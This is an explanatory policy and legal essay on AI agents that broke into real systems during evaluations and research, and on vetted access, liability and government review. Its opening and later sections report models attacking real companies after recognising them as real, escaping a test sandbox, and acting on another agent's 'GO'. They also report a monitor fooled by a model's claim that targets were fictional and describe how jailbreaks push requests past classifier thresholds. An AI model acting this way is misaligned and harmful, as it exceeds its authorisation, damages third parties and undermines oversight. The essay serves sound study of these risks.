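OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, covering six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

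- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
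- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It later added a fourth case, from January 2026, and revised its explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

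### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the agent was researching medical spending, not testing security. Early on 19 June, local time, the internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model read patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

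### Whether anyone had the necessary intent

The main American hacking offence requires intentional access without authorisation, as does the offence of recklessly causing damage. Britain's basic offence and Australia's offence of accessing restricted data both require the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

OpenAI intended its models to attack the targets in the benchmark, but there is no sign that any employee chose Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning looks more incriminating. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another decided that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. If an employee had written these notes, prosecutors would have much of their case, and American law often holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work. But a model isn't an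 employee, and although OpenAI's staff knew in May that an agent had reached the internet, that is very different from knowing that agents would break into another company.

In Anthropic's cases, neither the developer nor the builder of the range had the intent, because both thought the range was sealed.

UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes an AI assistant in Australia that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system after its user asked for a place in a full class. Under the reasoning in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the user, and probably not the toolmaker, accessed the gym's site. But the user wanted a booking, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a crime unless the user knew what the assistant would do.

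### Negligence and contracts

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and caused a loss for which courts award damages. The victim doesn't have to prove intent.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was the developer, the evaluator and the owner of the test range, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which company was careless. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that it had tested the sandbox and that the models escaped through previously unknown flaws. A laboratory that had the same accident today would have a weaker defence, because everyone in the industry now knows it can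 happen.

Fault is harder to divide in Anthropic's cases. Irregular chose a fictional company name that matched a real web domain. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could look. Either company could have caught the open connection by checking it beforehand or by reading the logs. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes to its tests "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that doesn't settle who is legally liable.

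A customer might be negligent for giving an agent wide powers without supervising it. But the gym user probably had no reason to expect a break-in, and the assistant's developer was better placed to foresee one.

Even a careless defendant might not have to pay much. The victims mostly seem to have lost staff time and had to replace credentials, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Victims also can't sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for negligent software design.

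A contract can settle whether a developer or an evaluator pays, or make a customer responsible for what its agent does. But it usually gives nothing to an outsider, such as the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These could prevent another accident and would make it easier for Anthropic to blame a partner that ignored them.

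### Who has to tell the victim

Breach-notification laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report a break-in, which it must first discover. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency might gain the power to make third parties quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers. This power would apply to companies that suffer a breach, not to a company whose agent causes one.

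So the victims depended largely on the AI companies' goodwill. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its models, and it had told Hugging Face by the next day. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach three days after it identified the cases. The Medicare case went much more slowly. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there took almost 36 hours to see the message, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

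### What prosecutors and courts have done

In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) said a law-enforcement response was possible. By 10 November, OpenAI still faced no charges in Australia. Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether this was because the company hadn't technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it isn't clear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

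Hugging Face doesn't seem eager to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

No court appears to have decided:

- whether a model's written reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge
- who "accesses" a computer when an agent enters it against its instructions
- whether an AI company owes a duty of care to strangers whose systems its agents might reach
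- whether a written limit in a prompt protects an operator whose agent ignores it

### Training agents to stay in scope

OpenAI's main technical remedy is to train models to attack only what the user has authorised. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope less than 1% of the time, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is a large improvement if the tests resemble customers' work.

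But these rates depend heavily on the test. In another OpenAI comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Yet outside evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and create fake identities. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

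A failure rate below 1% could still mean many break-ins. The six runs in Anthropic's July report were about 0.004% of the runs it searched, and they affected three organisations. To be 95% confident that a model's rate is below that rate, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs without a failure.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do on the real internet. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

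### Proposed rules and their weaknesses

The simplest proposal is to write down which systems the agent may attack. None of Anthropic's prompts did this, and in reruns Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it encountered clues that it lacked authorisation. A written scope also lets a court compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. But agents don't always stay within the scope. In a test that began on 25 July, Britain's AI Security Institute named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, and still recorded 19 events outside the scope. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them and another laboratory's models caused the rest.

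Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends logging agents' actions, watching for unauthorised behaviour and keeping a way to halt them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A log helps only if someone reads it correctly, and AI monitors can make mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's claim that none of its targets were real.

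Isolated test ranges would keep mistakes away from real systems. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, argues for a government range with named owners and firm deadlines. He acknowledges a commercial interest, as his company sells AI planning software to military commands. Named owners would make it easier to establish who was careless. However, isolated ranges are less realistic, and OpenAI's models escaped from one. A range also wouldn't have prevented the Medicare breach, because that agent was doing ordinary research.

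Australia wants AI companies to report incidents rapidly, and plans a regulator that could fine those that don't. The duty would cover "misaligned behavior", which could produce far more reports than officials can read. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but the search found no other incidents as severe as the four already known. Quick reports are also more likely to be wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation was. Still, a deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach could have brought the report forward by weeks.

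An Australian government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would avoid the need to prove intent, but courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. It would also focus on the developer even when a customer or the owner of a test range made the mistake.

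Strict liability would make a company pay for the damage however careful it had been. This would help victims, who can't see the logs they would need to prove carelessness. But it would give companies a reason not to look for break-ins that nobody else has noticed. At least two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases found out about the break-ins only because Anthropic searched its own records, so strict liability would probably have to come with a legal duty to search.

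## Giving the strongest tools only to vetted defenders

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can decide who gets to use the model's most dangerous abilities before any intrusion happens, whereas courts can judge an intrusion only afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this through vetted access, checking a customer's identity and purpose before providing a model that refuses fewer requests. Their rules amount to private regulation and probably affect more security workers than export law does.

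### The case for judging the user

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from someone preparing either a patch or an attack. The word "my" doesn't help distinguish them, because anyone can download the document library and call it theirs. A filter that uses only the text of the request therefore can't block the thief without also blocking the volunteers.

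Knowing the user's identity gives the provider information that the request lacks. A hospital's security team has an employer, a record of past work and something to lose. The provider can compare a request with months of the customer's earlier ones, and can end the customer's access in minutes. If an attack happens, the police can start with a real name. TechRound quotes OpenAI as saying that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access.

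Permission to attack a system comes from its owner, and checking a customer's identity doesn't show that the owner has agreed. A fully vetted tester can still attack a company that hasn't given permission. Vetting therefore works only alongside promises from the customer about permitted use and monitoring of whether the customer keeps them.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. These measures hindered security professionals, so OpenAI relaxed them for users who verified their identity. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, users submitted a photo of a government ID, and the identity-checking company Persona processed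 it. Researchers who wanted a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme, but only those who passed the most thorough checks would get the new model. At the time, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

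By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user with ordinary access asks for a proof of concept with a working exploit, GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With verified access, the same model writes a deliberately vulnerable practice server and an exploit for it. When the user then asks to run the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with verified access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, writes the attack and tries it on the practice server.

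The published request doesn't show that the user owns the live website, and GPT-5.5-Cyber doesn't require proof. OpenAI had vetted the user and otherwise relied on the user's promises and its own monitoring.

### The Daybreak tiers

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows the rules that OpenAI now applies.

| Access | Who can apply | Models that refuse less | Intended work |
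| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No application needed | None | Secure code review, patching, planning for likely attacks |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol and some other general models, but not Astra | Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, incident response, testing patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | The Blue models, Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
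| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber as well | As for Red |

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check, and sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. An organisation applies by form. Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then reviews its eligibility and suitability. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires Red customers to sign in through a company-wide login system. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

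Blue is much weaker than Red for offensive work because it removes many of the blocks imposed by classifiers outside the model but leaves in place the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95%. Professional exploit writers therefore gain little from Blue, though it may still help a great deal with malware analysis or patches.

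In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Blue also covers fewer of the latest models than Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol still have their standard safeguards under Blue, though OpenAI says it is working on extending lower refusals on Astra to Blue users.

The Critical rating adds further controls. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI released Astra broadly without making all its cyber abilities equally accessible. By contrast, OpenAI restricts access to the whole of GPT-6 Cyber. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is rated High, but needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. By default, customers can connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses they have registered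 in advance, which makes a stolen access key hard to use from elsewhere.

Vetting can also make a model stricter. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

### What the usage policies forbid

Approved Daybreak customers must still accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. The policy also forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may develop exploits and analyze malware within those limits.

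In May OpenAI said its safeguards would still block verified users from malicious activities including credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Yet in August it published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agrees to write a Mac program that gets around password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to write it even with Blue access. Cookies can let a thief take over accounts where the victim is already logged in, but a red team might need such a program to test a company's laptops. Whether a technique is acceptable at the Red level therefore depends largely on authorisation, which the model can't easily check.

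The policy is narrower than some anti-hacking law because it requires explicit permission to test a system. Belgium's safe harbour protects a researcher who tests a system without asking first, as long as she meets its conditions. If she used Daybreak for the same test, she would break OpenAI's terms. So would an American researcher whom federal prosecutors would decline to charge under the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research. OpenAI has some reason for requiring permission, since it can't examine each researcher's good faith, but its contract forbids some research that governments allow.

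Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities without authorisation and creating malware, but the company supports looking for flaws when a system's owner has agreed.

### Anthropic's filtered and restricted models

The split between the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 depends heavily on Fable 5's classifiers. These block security requests that Anthropic considers harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and those it considers ambiguous, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably benign, because Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin, which is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

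Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for likely harm, and the requests Anthropic most wants to stop score 70 or more. If it blocks only those requests, an attacker who words a request carefully enough to score 65 gets an answer. Blocking everything above 40 would stop that attacker, but also a volunteer whose question about an overflow in the document library scores 50.

The wider margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. A trick that lowers every score by 20 points would get a request that scores 60 past the lower threshold, but one that scores 75 would drop only to 55 and still be blocked. Anthropic says the jailbreaks people had reported by the end of June reached only into the margin or slightly beyond it; a universal jailbreak, however, would get past the margin too.

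Anthropic accepted these mistaken blocks so that it could release the model's other abilities to everyone. A week before the release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities generally.

Project Glasswing is the main way to get the less restricted model. It began in April with roughly 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries. The new members include power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, as well as companies and nonprofits whose code many others rely on. Before getting access, they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list. Members use the model to scan their code, write patches and test their defences.

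Anthropic chose partners largely by how much harm an attack on them could do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This method has an advantage over judging applicants by size or reputation, because an attack on even a tiny project can do great harm if phones and hospitals depend on its code. The five volunteers might qualify by this measure if Anthropic noticed them.

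People outside Glasswing have fewer options. Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, uses Anthropic's public models. Trusted security teams can request the tools Anthropic built to help Glasswing partners find flaws. In June, the company also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks, though this may not help a researcher working alone. Individual researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting company HackerOne, but this tests Anthropic's safeguards and doesn't give them access to Mythos 5.

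### Google and an open-weight developer

In 2025, Google often kept its security agents to itself and shared the results. Its CodeMender agent writes patches for open-source software, and Google's researchers reviewed each patch before offering it to the project. By October 2025, they had contributed 72 fixes this way. Volunteers who receive a patch need no identity check or hardware key because they aren't given an exploit tool. But Google chooses which projects to help, and the volunteers can't use the agent to investigate vulnerabilities they suspect.

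That April, Google also offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research. The December 2024 version of its general AI use policy prohibits malware and phishing but lets Google make exceptions for purposes such as education or science.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can't vet people who download its models and run them on their own machines. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a licence that let people use and change the model freely, with the main unusual condition that very large commercial products display its name. Moonshot could have added a clause against hacking, but it couldn't have checked whether users obeyed it. A later version, Kimi K2.7, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon tasks. For work at that level, both criminals and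 researchers whom OpenAI turns down can use Kimi K2.7 instead.

### Promote, manage or deny

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, proposed a more systematic way of allocating access in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It suggests that developers choose one of three approaches according to how dangerous a capability is:

- **Promote access:** make lower-risk capabilities widely available and encourage defenders to adopt them.
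- **Manage access:** for riskier capabilities, control who can use them and under what conditions.
- **Deny by default:** refuse nearly everyone the most dangerous capabilities, but still let selected defenders use them.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, so that they can prepare before attackers get similar abilities. The developer should also consider what a defender is responsible for and how well it can use and protect the tool. A power company with no security staff may need the help more than a bank, but may also be more likely to lose control of an exploit tool.

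OpenAI's tiers fit this scheme quite well. Ordinary users can get secure code review, Blue and Red manage access to riskier work, and access to GPT-6 Cyber is close to denied by default. Mythos 5 is also near the strict end.

The scheme is harder to apply when capabilities spread. If a freely downloadable model can already write a kind of exploit, keeping that ability behind an identity check mainly inconveniences defenders who follow the rules. The ability should then move into a less restrictive category. The proposal leaves that decision to the developer, who may be slow to make it because nobody blames a company for an attack it refused to help with, and false refusals (legitimate requests that a model or classifier blocks) rarely make the news.

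### Criteria set by the seller

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI promised to use "objective criteria and methods" for access, including strong identity checks. Some current criteria are objective, such as age and whether the applicant has a hardware key. Others rely heavily on judgement, including the risks, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security firm can demonstrate that ability more easily than a student with an unusual idea.

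OpenAI also sells its own tool for finding and fixing flaws, Codex Security, and Anthropic sells Claude Security, so other security companies that want the strongest models must apply to a competitor. No public evidence shows that either company has rejected an applicant for competing with it, but an outsider would have trouble finding out if it had.

The rules on resale already favour some firms over others. Ordinary Daybreak access is for internal work, and OpenAI's guidance excludes "externally offered security services". But in August OpenAI let companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and use them in work with customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A small consultancy that tests other companies' networks would need to join a separate partner programme.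 The distinction has a safety rationale, because OpenAI can more easily supervise a few large partners, but it also helps firms that are already big.

### Refusals and suspensions

An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check has almost no right of appeal. She may be able to try again, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. A customer who loses access for suspicious activity has somewhat more recourse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day period and says customers who think the company made a mistake can contact support if they need access back sooner.

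OpenAI admits that its monitoring sometimes flags legitimate research. If a customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may also suspend the whole organisation because of one person's activity. Seven days is a short wait for someone reviewing old code, but a hospital dealing with a network break-in could lose its best tool for the whole emergency.

Vetting sometimes goes wrong. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, describes a user who passed verification, received a welcome email and lost access a day later without explanation. OpenAI has since said that it removed Blue access from some individuals while correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. The forum user may have had a different problem, but people in either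 position needed a way to get the decision reviewed.

### Volunteers and organisations abroad

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives defenders a useful head start, but worries that companies able to pay for access depend on open-source projects that can't. Those projects may then receive a flood of AI-generated bug reports without the same tools to deal with them.

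To narrow this gap, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Open-source maintainers and nonprofits can seek help through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but applying guarantees neither funding nor access to any model. Selected maintainers of critical projects can also get Codex Security.

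The business check may be a bigger obstacle than money for the five volunteers. Red is for organisations, and five people in four countries who have never registered a company might have little to show Persona. Each of them could apply for Blue separately, which would help with triage and patches but not much with advanced exploits. A researcher who works under a pseudonym, as many do, would first have to reveal her identity to two companies.

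Access also varies by country. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and people in unsupported regions can't get approval, however good their credentials. Glasswing included foreign organisations from early on, but the June export order interrupted their access overnight. Even a company that treats all its customers equally can't promise reliable access if a government may withdraw it.

Governments now depend on companies' choices about who gets access. In April, OpenAI wasn't offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to American government agencies, although they were in talks. In September, OpenAI announced that it would give Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine has a strong case, since its national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Still, a private company was deciding which country at war would get advanced security tools, and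 governments have usually made that decision when the tools were weapons.

### The companies' replies

OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally who may defend themselves, and that verifying users lets it serve far more people than choosing a short list of partners would. Its plans for thousands of individual users support this for the lower tier, but offer less support for the top tier, where GPT-6 Cyber has gone to a small number of organisations, much as Mythos Preview did in April.

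OpenAI has also argued that wide access makes everyone safer. When it released GPT-5.6, it said the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so safeguards should focus on stopping misuse at scale without restricting everyday defensive work. It warned that this advantage might shrink. GPT-6 Cyber's results on Linux suggest it has, which makes tighter control of the newer model easier to justify. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited time to get advanced AI to defenders before the same offensive abilities spread widely. If OpenAI is right, long queues for approval also create risk, because they use up some of that time.

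Anthropic agrees that the present numbers are far too small. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and says it is trying to build safeguards that would allow this. It has also called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and gives defenders more certainty about access. Both companies could reasonably add that a mistaken approval can do more harm than a mistaken refusal, since it might let someone attack a hospital, whereas a rejected applicant is usually left with a slightly weaker model. That justifies some caution in borderline cases, but it doesn't justify withholding an explanation from rejected applicants.

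### What law could add

A law could leave vetting to the companies and regulate how they do it, starting with an independent audit. Auditors would examine a sample of approvals, refusals and suspensions, including approvals of customers who later misused the model. They could also see criteria that a company shouldn't publish because impostors would study them. The company could publish summary figures, such as approval rates by country and type of applicant, and how often it reversed a decision. Auditors should look as hard for wrongly rejected defenders as for wrongly approved attackers, or the companies will respond by refusing more people.

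A non-discrimination duty would address the conflict of interest. American antitrust law mostly lets a company choose its customers, so a security firm might have no claim if OpenAI or Anthropic rejected it for being a competitor. A broad duty to serve every qualified applicant would be risky, because companies might approve doubtful customers to avoid lawsuits. A narrower duty could forbid them to reject applicants because they sell a rival product, are small, or have no registered company but can prove their identity and work in other ways. Sanctions and export law would still limit whom a provider could serve abroad.

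Rejected applicants also need reasons and a human review. American lenders already have to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, at least on request. AI companies will object that explanations would help fraudsters learn which check they failed. The law could require explanations only for ordinary problems, such as an unreadable document, and send suspected fraud to an independent reviewer who sees the evidence. Suspensions should have a faster process, perhaps with a decision within a day for anyone responding to a live attack.

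Providers reasonably worry that if they approve a customer who then attacks a hospital, the hospital may sue them for careless vetting. The easiest way to avoid this is to reject anyone unusual, including many independent researchers. A statute could protect a provider from such suits if it followed an audited procedure, monitored use and acted quickly on warning signs. American law similarly protects banks from civil suits when they report suspicious transactions. Protecting providers would make it harder for the hospital to recover its losses, so the conditions would have to be strict. The statute also shouldn't cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, because vetting the customer doesn't stop a model from leaving its target on its own.

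## Government review before release

Supporters of government review want a public procedure in which every developer of a sufficiently capable model takes the same tests before release and can challenge the result. An audit of a company's vetting decisions would still let the company decide whether to release a dangerous model at all, and supporters don't think a business should make that decision alone when it earns money from the release. They also don't want the decision to depend on a sudden letter to one company, like the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

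In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the think tank Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a model temporarily. But it wants Congress to grant that power by statute, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

The main appeal of reviewing a model before release is that no customer depends on it yet, whereas the June order interrupted work that customers had already built around Fable 5. The developer can also repair a weak safeguard before users get exploits through it, which matters because the developer can't take back an exploit that a user has saved.

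### The order of 2 June

In the United States, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a test and a review process.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies choose a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Under the order, the decision doesn't depend on what the developer built the model for, so a tool for defenders could pass the threshold as easily as any other model.

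Under the review process, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The 30 days come before even the trusted partners get the model. The order's aim is for those partners to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so a full review would delay access for some of the people who need the model most.

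Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer limits only the powers in Section 3, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It names the laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and specifically mentions using AI agents to take data that is later used in a crime. It creates no new offence, so a tester with the owner's permission is in the same legal position as before. The law firm Ropes & Gray still advises companies to check whether their agents could exceed authorised access.

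### The August framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, an official confirmed that the framework was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to companies the next day but didn't publish it. People at the meeting couldn't scan or photograph the document, so some were working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

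*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the AI Now Institute also lists Microsoft.

The known terms come from people briefed on the meetings. An August article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), says the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies review the model and want a version as close to release as possible.

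The framework does not cover open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The White House could therefore review a closed model that finds exploits, but not an equally capable one that anyone can download.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Because the commitments are only "morally binding", a company can break them without breaking the law.

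The Center for American Progress argues that the review is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler, the head of BIS, later reminded companies that his agency had tools to use if they ignored the voluntary process, which makes refusing risky for a developer.

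### The EU's binding duties

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of what it can do. Providers must test their models, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

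In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and its examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. OpenAI sells both abilities to defenders in GPT-6 Cyber. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model around the time of release, but they don't have to wait for approval.

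GPT-6 Cyber probably falls under these duties, because OpenAI made it from Astra and Commission guidance treats further training by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle. A small firm that retrains another company's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The duties don't cover a model that can do little besides find exploits, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

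No exemption from these duties covers commercial defensive work. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, and systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 55 comes closest to a defensive exemption by excluding components used only for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure. This keeps some security tools at power companies out of the Act's separate high-risk category, but it doesn't exempt the model inside them from these duties.

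### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to foundation models (broad models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

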